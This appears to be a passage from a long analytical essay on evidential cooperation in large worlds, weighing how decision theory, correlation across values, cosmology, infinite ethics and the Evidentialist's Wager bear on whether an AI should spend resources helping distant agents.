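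Finnveden remains "quite uncertain" how much less a person influences people with other values than people with the same values, but he doesn't think the difference is huge. He estimates that the influence on people with other values is at least 10% as strong, which is an average over his uncertainty. For example, there could be a one-in-five chance that it is half as strong and a four-in-five chance that there is none. In that case, an AI that acted on the average would probably get nothing back.

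### Making the choice more abstract

Even agents who reason alike may face very different options. If one civilization is deciding what to build around a star and another is deciding how to treat animals, neither choice has an obvious counterpart for the other civilization. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* mentions unpublished work that concludes such differences make ECL irrelevant. The FAQ argues against this conclusion because the agents' choices could correlate at a more abstract level, when each decides whether to commit to doing its best from then on for the combined values of the agents it cooperates with. It expresses optimism that this commitment is possible, that many different agents would think of it, and that they would all be in similar situations when deciding whether to make it.

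Finnveden similarly proposes that an agent could decide to look for a joint policy that would leave every participant better off than if they all pursued their own goals, and then to carry out its own part. The argument for adopting this procedure doesn't refer to anyone's particular goals or circumstances, so one agent's decision to adopt it could be evidence about very different agents. Finnveden isn't sure that a rough human attempt at the procedure would be evidence about the far more sophisticated version an advanced agent might use. Agents might also look for other procedures that suit them better.

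A commenter on the FAQ doubts that the abstract commitment would hold. Suppose an agent resolves today to help others, and next year it faces a concrete choice in which helping them would set back its own goals. Its choice then is evidence about agents who face that concrete choice, not about those deciding whether to make the resolution. By then it also knows what it resolved, so it gets no more good news about the resolution by keeping it. People could try to bind themselves in cruder ways, such as spending time in communities with different values. But the more specific the method, the fewer distant agents are making a comparable decision.

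The same commenter notes that an idealized agent could change its own values and have them change back if the argument for ECL turns out to be confused. An AI that could reliably rewrite its own goals would be closer to this ideal than any human is, so the objection is more serious for people and early AIs than for an advanced AI. The advanced AI would still need reason to believe that its distant partners could bind themselves too.

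### Correlation as a matter of belief

Oesterheld points out that correlations between decisions make sense only if probabilities measure degrees of belief, whereas the dispute so far has treated the strength of a correlation as a fact that an AI could get right or wrong. If two similar agents cooperate every time, a record of their choices contains no correlation, because their choices never vary. But someone who doesn't yet know what the agents will do can treat one agent's choice as strong evidence about the other's. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, likewise assumes that choices correlate only because the agents believe they might be following similar algorithms.

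Two AIs could agree about everything they can observe and still disagree about how strongly their choices are correlated. To decide whether to give, an AI has to predict what others will do if it gives and what they will do if it keeps. It does only one of these, so it can never test the other prediction. It could check the prediction for the option it chose if the others were its neighbors, but it can't check either prediction for civilizations it can't observe. It will therefore never discover whether it missed gains by wrongly thinking strangers were unlike it, or gave to strangers who didn't respond because it wrongly thought they were like it. Without feedback to improve how they judge correlations, different AIs may not settle on the same method.

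Such disagreements could prevent a bargain. In Finnveden's example of paperclip and staple maximizers, a deal was possible because the product of the gains and the two sides' relative influences, 6 × 1/2 × 1/2, is greater than 1. If the staple maximizers put their relative influence at a quarter instead of a half, the product would be 0.75 and no deal would benefit both sides by their own estimates. If paperclip maximizers thought all correlations were twice as strong as staple maximizers did, the relative influences would stay the same and the disagreement would do no harm. But a disagreement about whether values affect correlation would change the relative influences, and human researchers disagree on that question.

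Jim assumes that there is an objective fact about whether two decisions are linked. He acknowledges that this is controversial but expects the same conclusions without the assumption. If there were no such fact, an agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) would still have its reason to cooperate, because it acts on the beliefs it has. But it would have no assurance that equally careful agents elsewhere share its beliefs about which decisions are linked. An AI could try to predict how those agents judge correlations, but it would need to know how their judgments relate to its own choice, which is the kind of prediction it was already unsure about.

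### Whether AIs are more alike than evolved minds

Finnveden thinks human decisions are less likely to be evidence about the decisions of distant misaligned AIs than about those of evolved aliens, because AI minds probably differ more from human minds and AIs will probably face different kinds of decisions. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that a distant superintelligence might also know every human action already, in which case its own decisions would give it no evidence about them.

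By the same criteria, an AI that controls a galaxy should be more closely correlated with other AIs in that position than with civilizations that haven't yet built any. Finnveden describes how this could outweigh other similarities. Suppose someone follows EDT and thinks that hardly anyone does so before advanced AI exists, but that many AIs do. That person might have more influence on the average AI than on the average agent at their own stage. The influence would be unequal, because those AIs would doubt that their choices are evidence about a population that mostly rejects EDT, so Finnveden still expects the product of the two sides' relative influences to be below 1.

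ECL would work best among AIs if similar training methods produced the same way of reasoning in systems with very different goals. Engineers on many planets might discover much the same methods, as they would the same arithmetic, and use them for whatever their species wanted. But training can shape a system's goals and its reasoning together. If it does, Jim's point about ancestry applies to AIs too, and the systems that reason most alike will tend to want similar things. AIs from different planets would also have learned from entirely different data.

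In a comment on the FAQ, Chi says that an AI's initial decision theory might depend on how it was trained. Chi also wonders whether an AI might reduce its correlation with others before it discovers ECL, and suggests making AIs aware of ECL early. Chi adds that correlation may not work in a way that makes this urgent.

Language models provide some early evidence, though only about systems built on Earth. A comment published with *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (2025) accepts that tests have found superrational tendencies in such models, but argues that cooperation at a distance between different models also requires other, possibly quite advanced, abilities. Without them, a model that simply expects others to reason as it does may cooperate with models that exploit it, and the comment cites some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this. A more direct test would be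 to train copies of one model toward conflicting goals and measure how often they still make the same choice about cooperating. Even a high rate of agreement would not show how well the result applies to AIs whose designers and training data had nothing in common.

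## What is lost when a premise is false

Suppose an AI controls 1,000 units of resources, each worth 1 unit of value to its own goals. It could instead use 400 of them to help distant agents, who would get 1.5 units of value from each. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

If every premise of the argument for ECL holds and other agents do likewise, the AI gives up 400 units and receives 600, so it ends up with 1,200 instead of 1,000. If the argument fails and nothing comes back, it ends up with 600 and has lost 40% of what it could have achieved. Let p be the probability that the argument holds. Giving is worthwhile if

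p × 600 > 400

so the AI breaks even at a probability of two thirds. This counts only one agent's payoff. If the argument holds, very many similar agents probably make the same choice, and some writers think this justifies giving at a much lower probability.

The break-even point also depends on the size of the gains. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* reports Oesterheld's estimate that acting on ECL is worth about as much to him as multiplying his resources by 1.5 to 5. An AI that gained that much from its 400 units would end up with 1,500 units at the low end of the estimate, where it would break even at a probability of 44%, and 5,000 at the high end, where it would break even at 9%.

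### Diminishing returns and irreversible choices

The AI loses 40% of its value only if its last 400 units are worth as much to it per unit as the rest. If value instead grows with the square root of resources, scaled so that 1,000 units are still worth 1,000, the remaining 600 units are worth about 775, so an AI that gets nothing back loses about 225, or 23%. If the help from others would still be worth 600, the AI breaks even when the cooperation has a 38% chance of working. An AI that has no use for more than 600 units loses nothing.

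The loss also depends on whether the AI can stop giving partway through. If it gives 400 units in ten installments of 40 and stops after the second because it has found a flaw in the argument, it loses 80 units. If it commits everything at the start, it loses all 400.

Changing the AI's goals is riskier still. Oesterheld considers building an AI that directly values what cooperators across the multiverse value, but warns that if ECL doesn't work, this is much worse than giving the AI its designers' own values. He sees an advantage in letting an AI work out ECL for itself, since it could stop spending resources on other civilizations if it discovered there were none. An AI whose goals had changed permanently would have no such reason to stop, because its new goals wouldn't count the spending as a loss. If it later acquired another 9,000 units and gave away the same share, it would lose a further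 3,600 by the standard of its original goals.

Being able to stop cooperating helps only with mistakes the AI can discover. It might find an error in its decision theory or learn that the universe is small, but it will never hear from a distant civilization that its help was useless.

### How the loss differs by premise

The table shows how the AI fares when different premises are false. In the two rows about misjudged values, the AI's partners make the same mistakes about its values as it makes about theirs.

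| Situation | AI's total if it gives | AI's total if it keeps | Who gains from its 400 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every premise holds | 1,200 | 1,000 | The recipients |
| CDT is right, and others give anyway | 1,200 | 1,600 | The recipients |
| CDT is right, and others keep | 600 | 1,000 | The recipients |
| There are no distant agents | 600 | 1,000 | Nobody |
| Values are misjudged, and gifts are useless | 600 | 1,000 | Nobody |
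| Values are misjudged, and gifts do equal harm | 0 | 1,000 | Nobody |
| Only agents with the same values are correlated | 600 | 1,000 | Agents with other values |

If CDT is right, the AI wastes 400 units by its own standard, even if others give and it ends up with 1,200. It would have received their gifts anyway, so it could have had 1,600 by giving nothing. A follower of EDT would reply that an AI that kept its resources would probably have found that the others had kept theirs too, leaving it with 1,000. Either way, the recipients gain 600 units from a sacrifice of 400, so someone who cared equally about everyone might not regret the mistake.

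If the world is small, the AI has built things to please civilizations that don't exist, although some of those things may have value for someone nearby, as a happy society would for its inhabitants. ECL can also fail if other agents exist but there are too few of them. In Chi and Aldred's example, where an AI can keep $1 or spread $3 of value over a million agents, giving is better only if there are more than about 94,000 agents, assuming that the AI's influence on each one stays the same.

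Misjudging other agents' values can make ECL a net loss even if the decision theory is right and there are plenty of partners. If half of all gifts are useless, the AI gives up 400 units and receives 300. Some gifts may also do harm. Oesterheld imagines a civilization of billions of happy, law-abiding aliens who make art and also enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent beings every year. An AI that created such a society to please agents who value happiness and art might horrify those who care about the victims. To break even, the AI needs two in three gifts to succeed if failed gifts are merely useless, and five in six if they do as much harm as successful ones do good.

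If the AI is correlated only with agents that share its values, they all give and get nothing in return. Its influence on them then multiplies the loss. If a million AIs share its goals and choose as it does, its decision to give is evidence that those goals lose 400 million units across the universe, while agents with other values receive 600 million and keep their own resources. Correlation across values may be weak or even absent, for the reasons given in the previous section. If gifts are worth 1.5 times as much to the recipient as to the giver, and there are equally many agents on each side, the AI breaks even only if it has at least two thirds as much influence on agents with other values as on those that share its own.

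### The dispute over decision theory

Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem since Nozick published it. In 1969 he reported that almost everyone found the answer obvious but that they split almost evenly on what it was, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% accepted or leaned toward taking both boxes and 31% toward taking one, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Those figures exclude the 714 of 1,785 respondents who skipped the question or didn't know enough about it.

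Decision theorists lean much more strongly against the evidential answer. Among 48 in the same survey, 73% favored two boxes and 21% favored one (*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*). *Philosophers on Philosophy* does not present such results as a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophy converges on it. Still, decision theorists know the arguments best, and their view is a reason to doubt that correlation without causation should guide action.

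No experiment can settle the dispute, so philosophers look for cases where one theory gives plainly bad advice. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* describes such a case against CDT, devised by Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

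1. At least one box must contain $3, because the seller can't have predicted that the buyer would take both.
2. A follower of CDT treats the contents as fixed, so he must think that at least one box is worth $1.50 or more on average. He buys it.
3. Whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller foresaw it and left it empty. It is therefore worth only $0.75 on average, and he loses $0.25.
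4. If the seller offers a day earlier to cancel the sale for $0.20, he accepts, because he can foresee the loss. He could have avoided it for nothing by not buying.

Arif Ahmed gives a simpler case. Let P be the claim that the past was such as to cause an agent to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 pays more whether or not P is true, so CDT seems to favor it. But P is true only if the agent takes Bet 2, so anyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1 and anyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. Some causal theorists have amended CDT to deal with the case, and James Joyce has questioned whether the agent faces a genuine decision.

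EDT has a similar weakness. In a case by Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, a reliable predictor knows whether a house has termites, which would cost its owner $1 million. The predictor sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if the house has termites or the owner will pay, but not both. Once the letter arrives, paying would indicate that the house has no termites, so EDT seems to recommend paying, although the payment does nothing to the house. The usual defense of EDT in medical cases, that the agent's desires already reveal the bad news, doesn't work here, though Ahmed has defended EDT in other ways.

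Even a decisive objection to ordinary CDT wouldn't establish ECL. The FAQ acknowledges that an updateless version of CDT avoids the trap with the two boxes, but that version wouldn't lead an agent to adopt ECL. ECL needs a positive reason to count correlation, and the cases against CDT provide one only if no causal theory can handle them.

### How large the universe is

The number of civilizations depends on the size of the universe and on how common civilizations are. Astronomers have found no life beyond Earth, so nobody knows how common they are. An infinite universe that is broadly similar throughout would contain infinitely many civilizations, even if they were extremely rare.

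Oesterheld thinks it is more likely than not that the universe contains vastly more agents than there are humans on Earth. Space may be infinite, or the universe may expand and collapse in endless cycles, with different civilizations in each. There would also be that many agents if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true.

Cosmologists often study the size of space by measuring its curvature. In the simplest models, space is finite if it curves like the surface of a sphere ("closed") and infinite if it is flat or curves the opposite way ("open"). *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) finds that most measurements are compatible with flat space. Data from the Planck satellite have historically been the exception, because on their own they suggested a closed universe.

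Newer data slightly favor an open universe. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), which uses a large survey of distant galaxies and gas, finds a preference for an open universe of about two standard deviations, which chance alone would produce about one time in twenty. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (Turner, Dhawan and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar preference by comparing the distances of exploding stars with the rate of cosmic expansion. The preference appears in all three collections of exploding stars, but leaving out the nearer ones weakens it, and in one collection reverses it. None of this evidence is strong enough to overturn the flat model.

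Even a perfect measurement of curvature would not show whether space is infinite. *The Topology of the Universe* (Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2026) calls the belief that it would "a long-standing misconception". Flat space can be finite if it loops back on itself, as in a video game where a character who leaves the screen on the right reappears on the left. If space looped within the distance astronomers can see, light from the early universe could reach Earth by more than one route, and matching circles would appear in different parts of the sky.

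Searches have found no such circles, which implies that the shortest loop through Earth is at least 98.5% as long as the diameter of the sphere from which the oldest visible light comes. Tests of a few particular shapes raise the limit to about 103%, and future instruments might raise it to 120%. Shorter loops could exist that don't pass through Earth. The universe could therefore still be finite and not much larger than the visible part. Observation could never prove that the universe is infinite, though it might one day show that it is finite.

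The case for a much larger universe is therefore mainly theoretical, and much of it rests on inflation, a period of extremely rapid expansion that most accounts place just after the Big Bang. In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin argue that every history with a nonzero probability happens in infinitely many regions. There would then be infinitely many civilizations exactly like ours, and infinitely many of every variation that physics allows. Some of these would reason as the AI does but want other things, though they might be very rare compared with those that share its goals.

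Inflation is the leading theory of the early universe, but *Analytic Singular Slow-roll Inflation* (2026) describes it as "only constrained, not yet observed". Physicists are still looking for a telltale pattern in the polarization of the oldest light. In *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026), an online poll of 1,675 people, only a narrow majority chose inflation as the best explanation of the early universe's puzzles, and only 11% favored many-worlds. The respondents were not a random sample of physicists. But a large world doesn't depend on many-worlds or inflation, because space could be infinite without either. On present evidence, the premise that the world is large looks safer than the claim that agents with different values are correlated.

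### Infinite worlds

An infinite universe would provide enough partners, but it would undermine the sums that make cooperation look worthwhile. Bostrom (2011) warns in *Infinite Ethics* that moral theories that add up value everywhere are "threatened with paralysis". If the world already contains infinite value, adding any finite amount leaves the total unchanged, so nothing an agent causes seems to matter.

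The same problem arises under ECL, even though an agent's choice could be evidence about infinitely many others. *On infinite ethics* similarly notes that an agent might influence infinitely many people, either causally or acausally. If infinitely many copies of an agent each gain $1, their total gain is infinite, and it is the same infinity if they each gain $2. In the example of the AI with 1,000 units, totals of 600, 1,000 or 1,200 per region would all add up to the same infinity across infinitely many regions. The AI would then have no reason to give, but no reason to keep its units either, because losing 400 in every region would not count as a loss.

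*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) considers an agent who is nearly certain that the world is infinite but sees some chance that it is finite, in which case its actions could make a difference. An AI that based its decisions on that chance would plan for a finite world, and ECL would work only if that world were still very large.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to compare infinite totals. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* treats expansionism as the leading one. An expansionist adds up the value inside a limited region, expands the region until it includes everything, and prefers the option whose running total eventually stays ahead, so 1,200 units of value in every region are better than 1,000.

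In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) reaches similar rankings with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. He gives 1 + 1 + 1 + … the value ω, so 2 + 2 + 2 + … is exactly 2ω. Suppose infinitely many AIs with the same goals are lined up at positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with 1,000 units.

| What happens | Total value for their shared goals |
|---|---|
| All keep their resources | 1,000ω |
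| All give, and all receive help from others | 1,200ω |
| All give, and none receives anything | 600ω |
| One AI wastes 400 units, and the rest keep theirs | 1,000ω − 400 |

With these numbers, the AI can again tell a good policy from a bad one, and one wasted gift from a gift wasted everywhere. But the method has to count outward from a starting point, and space has no natural center. This matters especially for ECL, since a policy that infinitely many agents follow can have infinitely many gains and losses. Suppose a policy adds 1 unit at every point to the right of some position and removes 1 unit at every point to the left. Counting from that position gives a total change of zero, but starting five places to the right gives a gain of 10, and starting five places to the left gives a loss of 10. The difficulty disappears if the average gain is positive in every large region. Ord says that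 his theory needs substantial further development before it could apply to a physically realistic universe.

Another proposal, UDASSA, gives each being less weight the longer the computer program needed to locate it. This can keep the total finite, but the weights depend on the choice of programming language. Holden Karnofsky considers it the best contender of its kind but also calls it arbitrary. Bostrom discusses a "causal approach", which assesses an act by the changes it causes. According to the FAQ, this approach is especially bad for ECL, since the act doesn't cause ECL's benefits.

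Infinite worlds may pose less of a problem for agents that care about averages. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) suggests that an average utilitarian who can affect only a finite part of an infinite world should add up how far the lives it affects are above or below the average elsewhere. This would give the agent the kind of additive goal that a compromise between regions needs. However, the suggestion applies to populations that differ only finitely, and an evidential agent may regard its choice as making a difference in infinitely many places.

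Bostrom finds the available repairs only partially effective. The FAQ replies that infinity is a problem for everyone who cares about the whole universe, whether or not they accept ECL. Oesterheld expects a solution to preserve most conclusions from the finite case. That is reasonable, since a theory that couldn't rank 1,200 units everywhere above 600 everywhere would be hard to accept. It is less reassuring when a policy helps some regions and harms others, because the proposed repairs may then give different answers about whether the AI has gained or lost.

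## Whether a small chance of being right justifies the spending

An AI that thinks ECL is probably mistaken might still act on it, because more could be at stake if ECL is right than if it is wrong. The break-even probability of two thirds in the 1,000-unit example is based on only one AI's gains and losses. If EDT is right and the AI's choice is evidence about a thousand agents who share its goals, the potential gain for those goals is a thousand times as large. If CDT is right, the AI's choice doesn't change what the other agents do, so it risks only its own 400 units.

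### The Evidentialist's Wager

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to altruists who are unsure which decision theory is correct. Coauthors Oesterheld and Treutlein had each found the argument independently.

The main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine instead of money. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if the predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and is empty otherwise. The predictor is right 99% of the time.

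1. By EDT's reckoning, taking only box B saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives on average, and taking both boxes saves 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1. The choice is worth 8.8 lives.
2. By CDT's reckoning, taking both boxes always saves exactly one more life.
3. Suppose the agent gives EDT a probability of only 1%. Weighted by probability, EDT's stakes are 0.088 lives and CDT's are 0.99, so the agent should take both boxes.
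4. If other agents face the same problem and tend to choose alike, taking one box is evidence that they save more lives too. This raises EDT's stakes but not CDT's. Once EDT's stakes are more than 11.25 times as high as before, the agent should take one box.
5. The correlation can be weak. If the agent's choice makes each of the others only one percentage point more likely to take one box, 1,025 of them are enough.

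MacAskill and colleagues consider these numbers conservative. They cite Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future human lives, so the wager works even if there are no aliens. It works only for altruistic agents, because a selfish agent doesn't care how many doses other people find. Likewise, an AI with purely local values would have no more at stake under EDT, however many agents chose as it did.

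### Applying the wager to ECL

*Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (Treutlein, 2018) outlines three wagers for the view that ECL should affect what people do. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the post uses a simple model with variables for correlations, gains from trade and the number of cooperators. These quantities also determine how much is at stake in the 1,000-unit example.

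Suppose m agents, counting the AI itself, share its values and choose as it does. If ECL works, each of them gives up 400 units and receives 600, so their common goals gain 200m. If CDT is right, the AI's decision to give costs those goals only 400. With p for the probability that ECL works, giving is better if

p × 200m > (1 − p) × 400

which means that p must be greater than 1/(1 + 0.5m).

| Like-valued agents who choose as the AI does (m) | Break-even probability |
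|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002% |

The calculation is the same if the AI accepts EDT but doubts that the universe is large. If there are no distant agents, it loses 400 units, and if there are very many, its goals gain 200m. An AI could therefore think the universe is much more likely to be small and still act as if it were large.

### When the multiplier works against the AI

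The other premises of ECL don't support a wager so easily. Suppose the AI is right about EDT and the size of the universe, but its choice is evidence only about agents who share its values. If it gives, the others give too and nothing comes back, so their common goals lose 400m. The multiplier now applies to the loss as well as the gain, and it cancels out:

p × 200m > (1 − p) × 400m

The break-even probability is two thirds whether m is one or a trillion. The same is true if the AI has misjudged what its partners want and agents that share the AI's values make the same mistake.

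| Premise in doubt | Change if it is true | Change if it is false | Break-even probability if m is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation is a reason to act | +200m | −400 | 0.2% |
| The world is large | +200m | −400 | 0.2% |
| Agents with other values are correlated | +200m | −400m | 67% |
| The AI can estimate partners' values | +200m | −400m | 67% |

An AI may doubt both that EDT is right and that its choices are correlated with those of agents with other values. Suppose it gives EDT a 1% chance of being right, and a million agents that share its values choose as it does. If it is 90% confident that agents with other values are correlated too, giving has an expected gain of about 1.4 million units. If it is 50% confident, giving has an expected loss of about a million. The low probability of EDT hardly affects the decision in either case, because nearly all the possible gains and losses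 arise only if EDT is right. The decision depends mainly on the disputed question of whether correlation extends across values.

These calculations assume that m is the same under both hypotheses about correlation, which may be wrong. Perhaps correlation is either broad, so that the AI's choice is evidence about many kinds of agent, or so fragile that it is evidence only about near-copies. If 10,000 like-valued agents choose as the AI does in the first case and only 1,000 in the second, the AI should give whenever broad correlation is more than 17% likely. But m could instead be smaller when correlation extends across values. If such correlation required a rare style of abstract reasoning, the AI might be correlated with only 1,000 like-valued agents, compared with 10,000 if agents chose alike because they shared values. The AI should then give only if it is more than 95% confident that correlation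 extends across values. It therefore needs an estimate of m under each hypothesis, and nobody has one.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* reaches a similar but more general conclusion. Cooperation benefits an AI only if other types of agent would contribute more to its goals than its own type would give up, with each amount weighted by how common the AI thinks that type is. Treutlein then adds agents who ignore ECL. If there are enough agents overall, the share who ignore it doesn't matter, as long as that share is the same for every value system. But if an AI is fairly sure that agents with its own values would cooperate and doubts that others would, its expected gains shrink while its expected losses stay the same, and a larger universe doesn't change this.

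The Evidentialist's Wager is an argument for doing what EDT recommends, so it favors giving only if EDT does. If the AI expects mainly agents that share its values to respond to its choice, EDT recommends keeping the 400 units, and the wager gives the AI a further reason to keep them.

MacAskill and colleagues accept a comparable result for their own example. Even someone almost certain of EDT should take both boxes if agents who tend to make the opposite choice greatly outnumber those who tend to make the same one. They think this unlikely, because people who have no reason to consider themselves special should expect others to resemble them. They add that exact equality between the two groups would be a striking coincidence, so EDT's stakes should be high in one direction or the other. This second point is weaker, because an agent who has no idea which group is larger would expect the effects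 to cancel out, even if it were certain that the groups weren't equal.

### Whether to hedge at all

The wager assumes that an agent should hedge, which means giving some weight to a theory it thinks is probably false. Someone might reply that people should simply do what the correct theory recommends. MacAskill and colleagues give several arguments for hedging, which include these cases:

- Box A contains a million doses of the cure if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and box B contains a stick of gum. CDT recommends taking both boxes, but only for the sake of the gum, while for EDT a million lives are at stake. Most people would presumably give up the gum.
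- Now box B also contains a million doses, and the gum is in box A along with the doses there. EDT still recommends taking box A alone, but only for the gum, while CDT recommends taking both boxes to save another million people. Taking both now seems right.
- A book from the year 10,000 proves which decision theory is correct, and costs $5 to read. EDT recommends taking one box without paying, and CDT recommends taking both boxes without paying. Yet when lives are at stake, it seems reckless not to buy the book.

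Each theory gives the same advice in the first two cases, so neither can explain why the best choice seems to change, but hedging can. The coauthors also ran an experiment in which people were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem when EDT's stakes were higher. This is evidence that people hedge, though it doesn't show that they should.

A harder problem is that an agent may also be unsure which rule to use for hedging. It then needs another rule to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended one competing rule, My Favourite Theory, which tells agents to follow whichever theory they think most likely. An AI that was 60% confident in CDT and followed this rule would keep all its resources, however large m was. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution.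 They leave open whether people should hedge between decision theories.

Others deny that EDT deserves any weight. The forum post *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives...* argues that a single clear failure should reduce a theory's probability to zero, in which case no number of correlated agents could give its recommendations any weight. Its example is the letter about termites, where EDT seems to recommend paying. One commenter replies that this standard is too strict, because every decision theory might fail it without some limit on which problems count.

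A probability of exactly zero is hard to defend when experts disagree. The wager also doesn't depend on evidential decision theory. MacAskill and colleagues point out that it works for any theory that counts correlations between agents, including functional decision theory, which recommends refusing to pay in the termite case. To avoid the wager by assigning zero probability, an AI would have to be certain that all such theories are false.

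### Comparing what is at stake under each theory

An agent can't hedge without a common scale for the stakes, which is a serious problem for people who are unsure about ethics. Suppose someone could save five people by killing one, and is torn between a theory that judges acts by their results and one that forbids killing. Neither theory specifies how many deaths are as bad as one breach of the rule against killing.

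MacAskill and colleagues argue that decision theories are easier to compare. EDT and CDT disagree only about which probabilities to use, so any outcome, such as a life saved, is worth the same to an agent whichever theory is correct. An AI with definite goals could therefore use those goals to measure the stakes under both theories.

The authors consider the objection that this scale "stacks the deck" in favor of EDT. A similar problem arises in comparing total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, with average utilitarianism, which averages it. If someone treats the two as having equal stakes in a world with one person, then in a world with a billion people, giving each person one more unit of welfare matters a billion times as much on the total view as on the average view. The total view would then win almost every time, which is often seen as a reason to reject that way of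 comparing them.

They reply that EDT can have the lower stakes. Suppose one box contains $10,000 for a good charity, and a second contains $20,000 for it if a 99% reliable predictor expected the agent to take only the second box. The agent also has an evil twin who always makes the same choice. The twin faces the same problem with half as much money, and gives his winnings to an organization that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. According to CDT, taking both boxes is still worth $10,000 more than taking only the second. According to EDT, taking only the second box would be worth $9,600 more without the twin, but his matching choice cancels $4,800 of that, leaving $4,800.

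The evil twin case shows that the scale doesn't guarantee higher stakes under EDT. But "The Evidentialist's Wager" argues that such cases are rare once there are very many correlated agents, so in practice EDT would still nearly always determine the choice.

A critic of that result could propose a different scale, such as variance normalization. If the AI's only options were to give 400 units or keep them, normalization would make the stakes equal under EDT and CDT, and the AI would follow the theory it thought more likely. But the case for normalization is weaker here, because it is mainly meant for comparing theories that have no common scale, and EDT and CDT appear to have one.

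### Very small probabilities

The wager can give enormous influence to a theory that is almost certainly false. If an AI thought ECL had a one-in-a-billion chance of working, and its doubts were only about decision theory, about two billion agents with similar values would be enough to justify giving. Philosophers call a way of deciding "fanatical" if it lets tiny chances of huge payoffs override everything else.

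Oesterheld's comparison with a box of a million balls doesn't answer this objection, because it applies only if the AI has an independent chance of influencing each agent. Doubts about decision theory apply to all the agents at once. If correlation isn't a reason to act, none of the two billion cases counts.

A better reply is that the probability isn't tiny. About 21% of the decision theorists in the 2020 survey favored taking one box. An AI that gave EDT that much weight, and was sure of the other premises, would need only eight agents with similar values to justify the spending. Many people also already accept that correlation can matter. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* observes that they would cooperate with a near twin in a prisoner's dilemma, but treat the question as mostly philosophical because such cases rarely come up.

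This reply works for the decision theory, but an AI that also relied on far-fetched possibilities about correlation would have to consider all of them, including ones where giving is disastrous. For example, its giving might be evidence that agents with other values keep their resources. If it acted on a one-in-a-billion chance of a huge gain, it would need a reason to ignore an equally likely loss of the same size. It could ignore probabilities below some cutoff, but any cutoff would be arbitrary.

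### Values that don't keep adding up

So far, the AI has valued every additional unit of a good equally, wherever it is. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* mostly sets aside agents for whom some good has diminishing returns across the whole multiverse. Other agents may recognize only a limited total amount of value.

Such values affect the wager differently depending on what the AI doubts. The table gives break-even probabilities when m is 1,000. In the second row, value grows with the square root of the total resources that serve the AI's goals anywhere in the universe. In the third row, a total of T units is worth T/(T + 1,000), so value always stays below 1.

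| How the AI values the universe-wide total | If it doubts EDT | If it doubts the world is large |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit counts equally | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Square root | 0.2% | 7% |
| Upper limit of 1 | 0.24% | 99.9% |

An AI that doubts EDT but knows the world is large faces nearly the same wager in every row. Its 400 units are a tiny part of a universe that already contains a great deal of what it wants, so losing them matters very little. The gains it would get if EDT is right matter less too, by about the same proportion.

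Doubts about the size of the world work differently if there is an upper limit on the value the AI can recognize. A large world would already contain almost that much value, so cooperation could add almost nothing, whereas 400 units would be a large share of all the value in a small world. The AI should therefore act as if the world were small unless it is almost certain that it isn't. This holds only if the limit applies to the whole universe. If each region had a separate limit, the gains would still add up across regions and the wager would still hold.

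### Infinite stakes on both sides

If infinitely many agents choose as the AI does, EDT's stakes seem to be infinite. MacAskill and colleagues handle this with an expansionist rule from Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, which adds up value outward from the agent's location. They use Frank Arntzenius's version for choices, in which one act is better than another if its expected value is higher in every region beyond a certain size. EDT's stakes grow without limit as the region expands, while CDT's stay the same, so the wager succeeds for "any non-zero credence" in EDT.

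That makes the worry about fanaticism worse, since no probability above zero is too small. It also doesn't settle the AI's doubts about correlation. In a region with m like-valued agents, the possible gain is 200m and the possible loss is 400m. Both grow in proportion as the region expands, so the AI still needs to be at least two-thirds confident that agents with other values are correlated.

The rule can also reverse which act is better if some people in an infinite world live in different places, even though everyone's welfare stays the same, because counting outward then reaches some people sooner and others later. This conflicts with the Pareto principle, according to which two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both. Amanda Askell has shown that those who keep this principle, along with some other very plausible assumptions,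 must accept that many infinite worlds can't be ranked against each other. MacAskill and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to people who want to avoid that result. An AI that accepted that result might have no basis for saying that a universe where everyone gives is better or worse than one where everyone keeps.

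## Trading by predicting a particular partner, and the risk of threats

Unlike an AI practicing ECL, an acausal trader picks out a particular partner and helps that partner only if it expects help in return. But finding and predicting partners takes a lot of resources, and an AI that responds to predicted offers may also respond to predicted threats.

### How a trade would work

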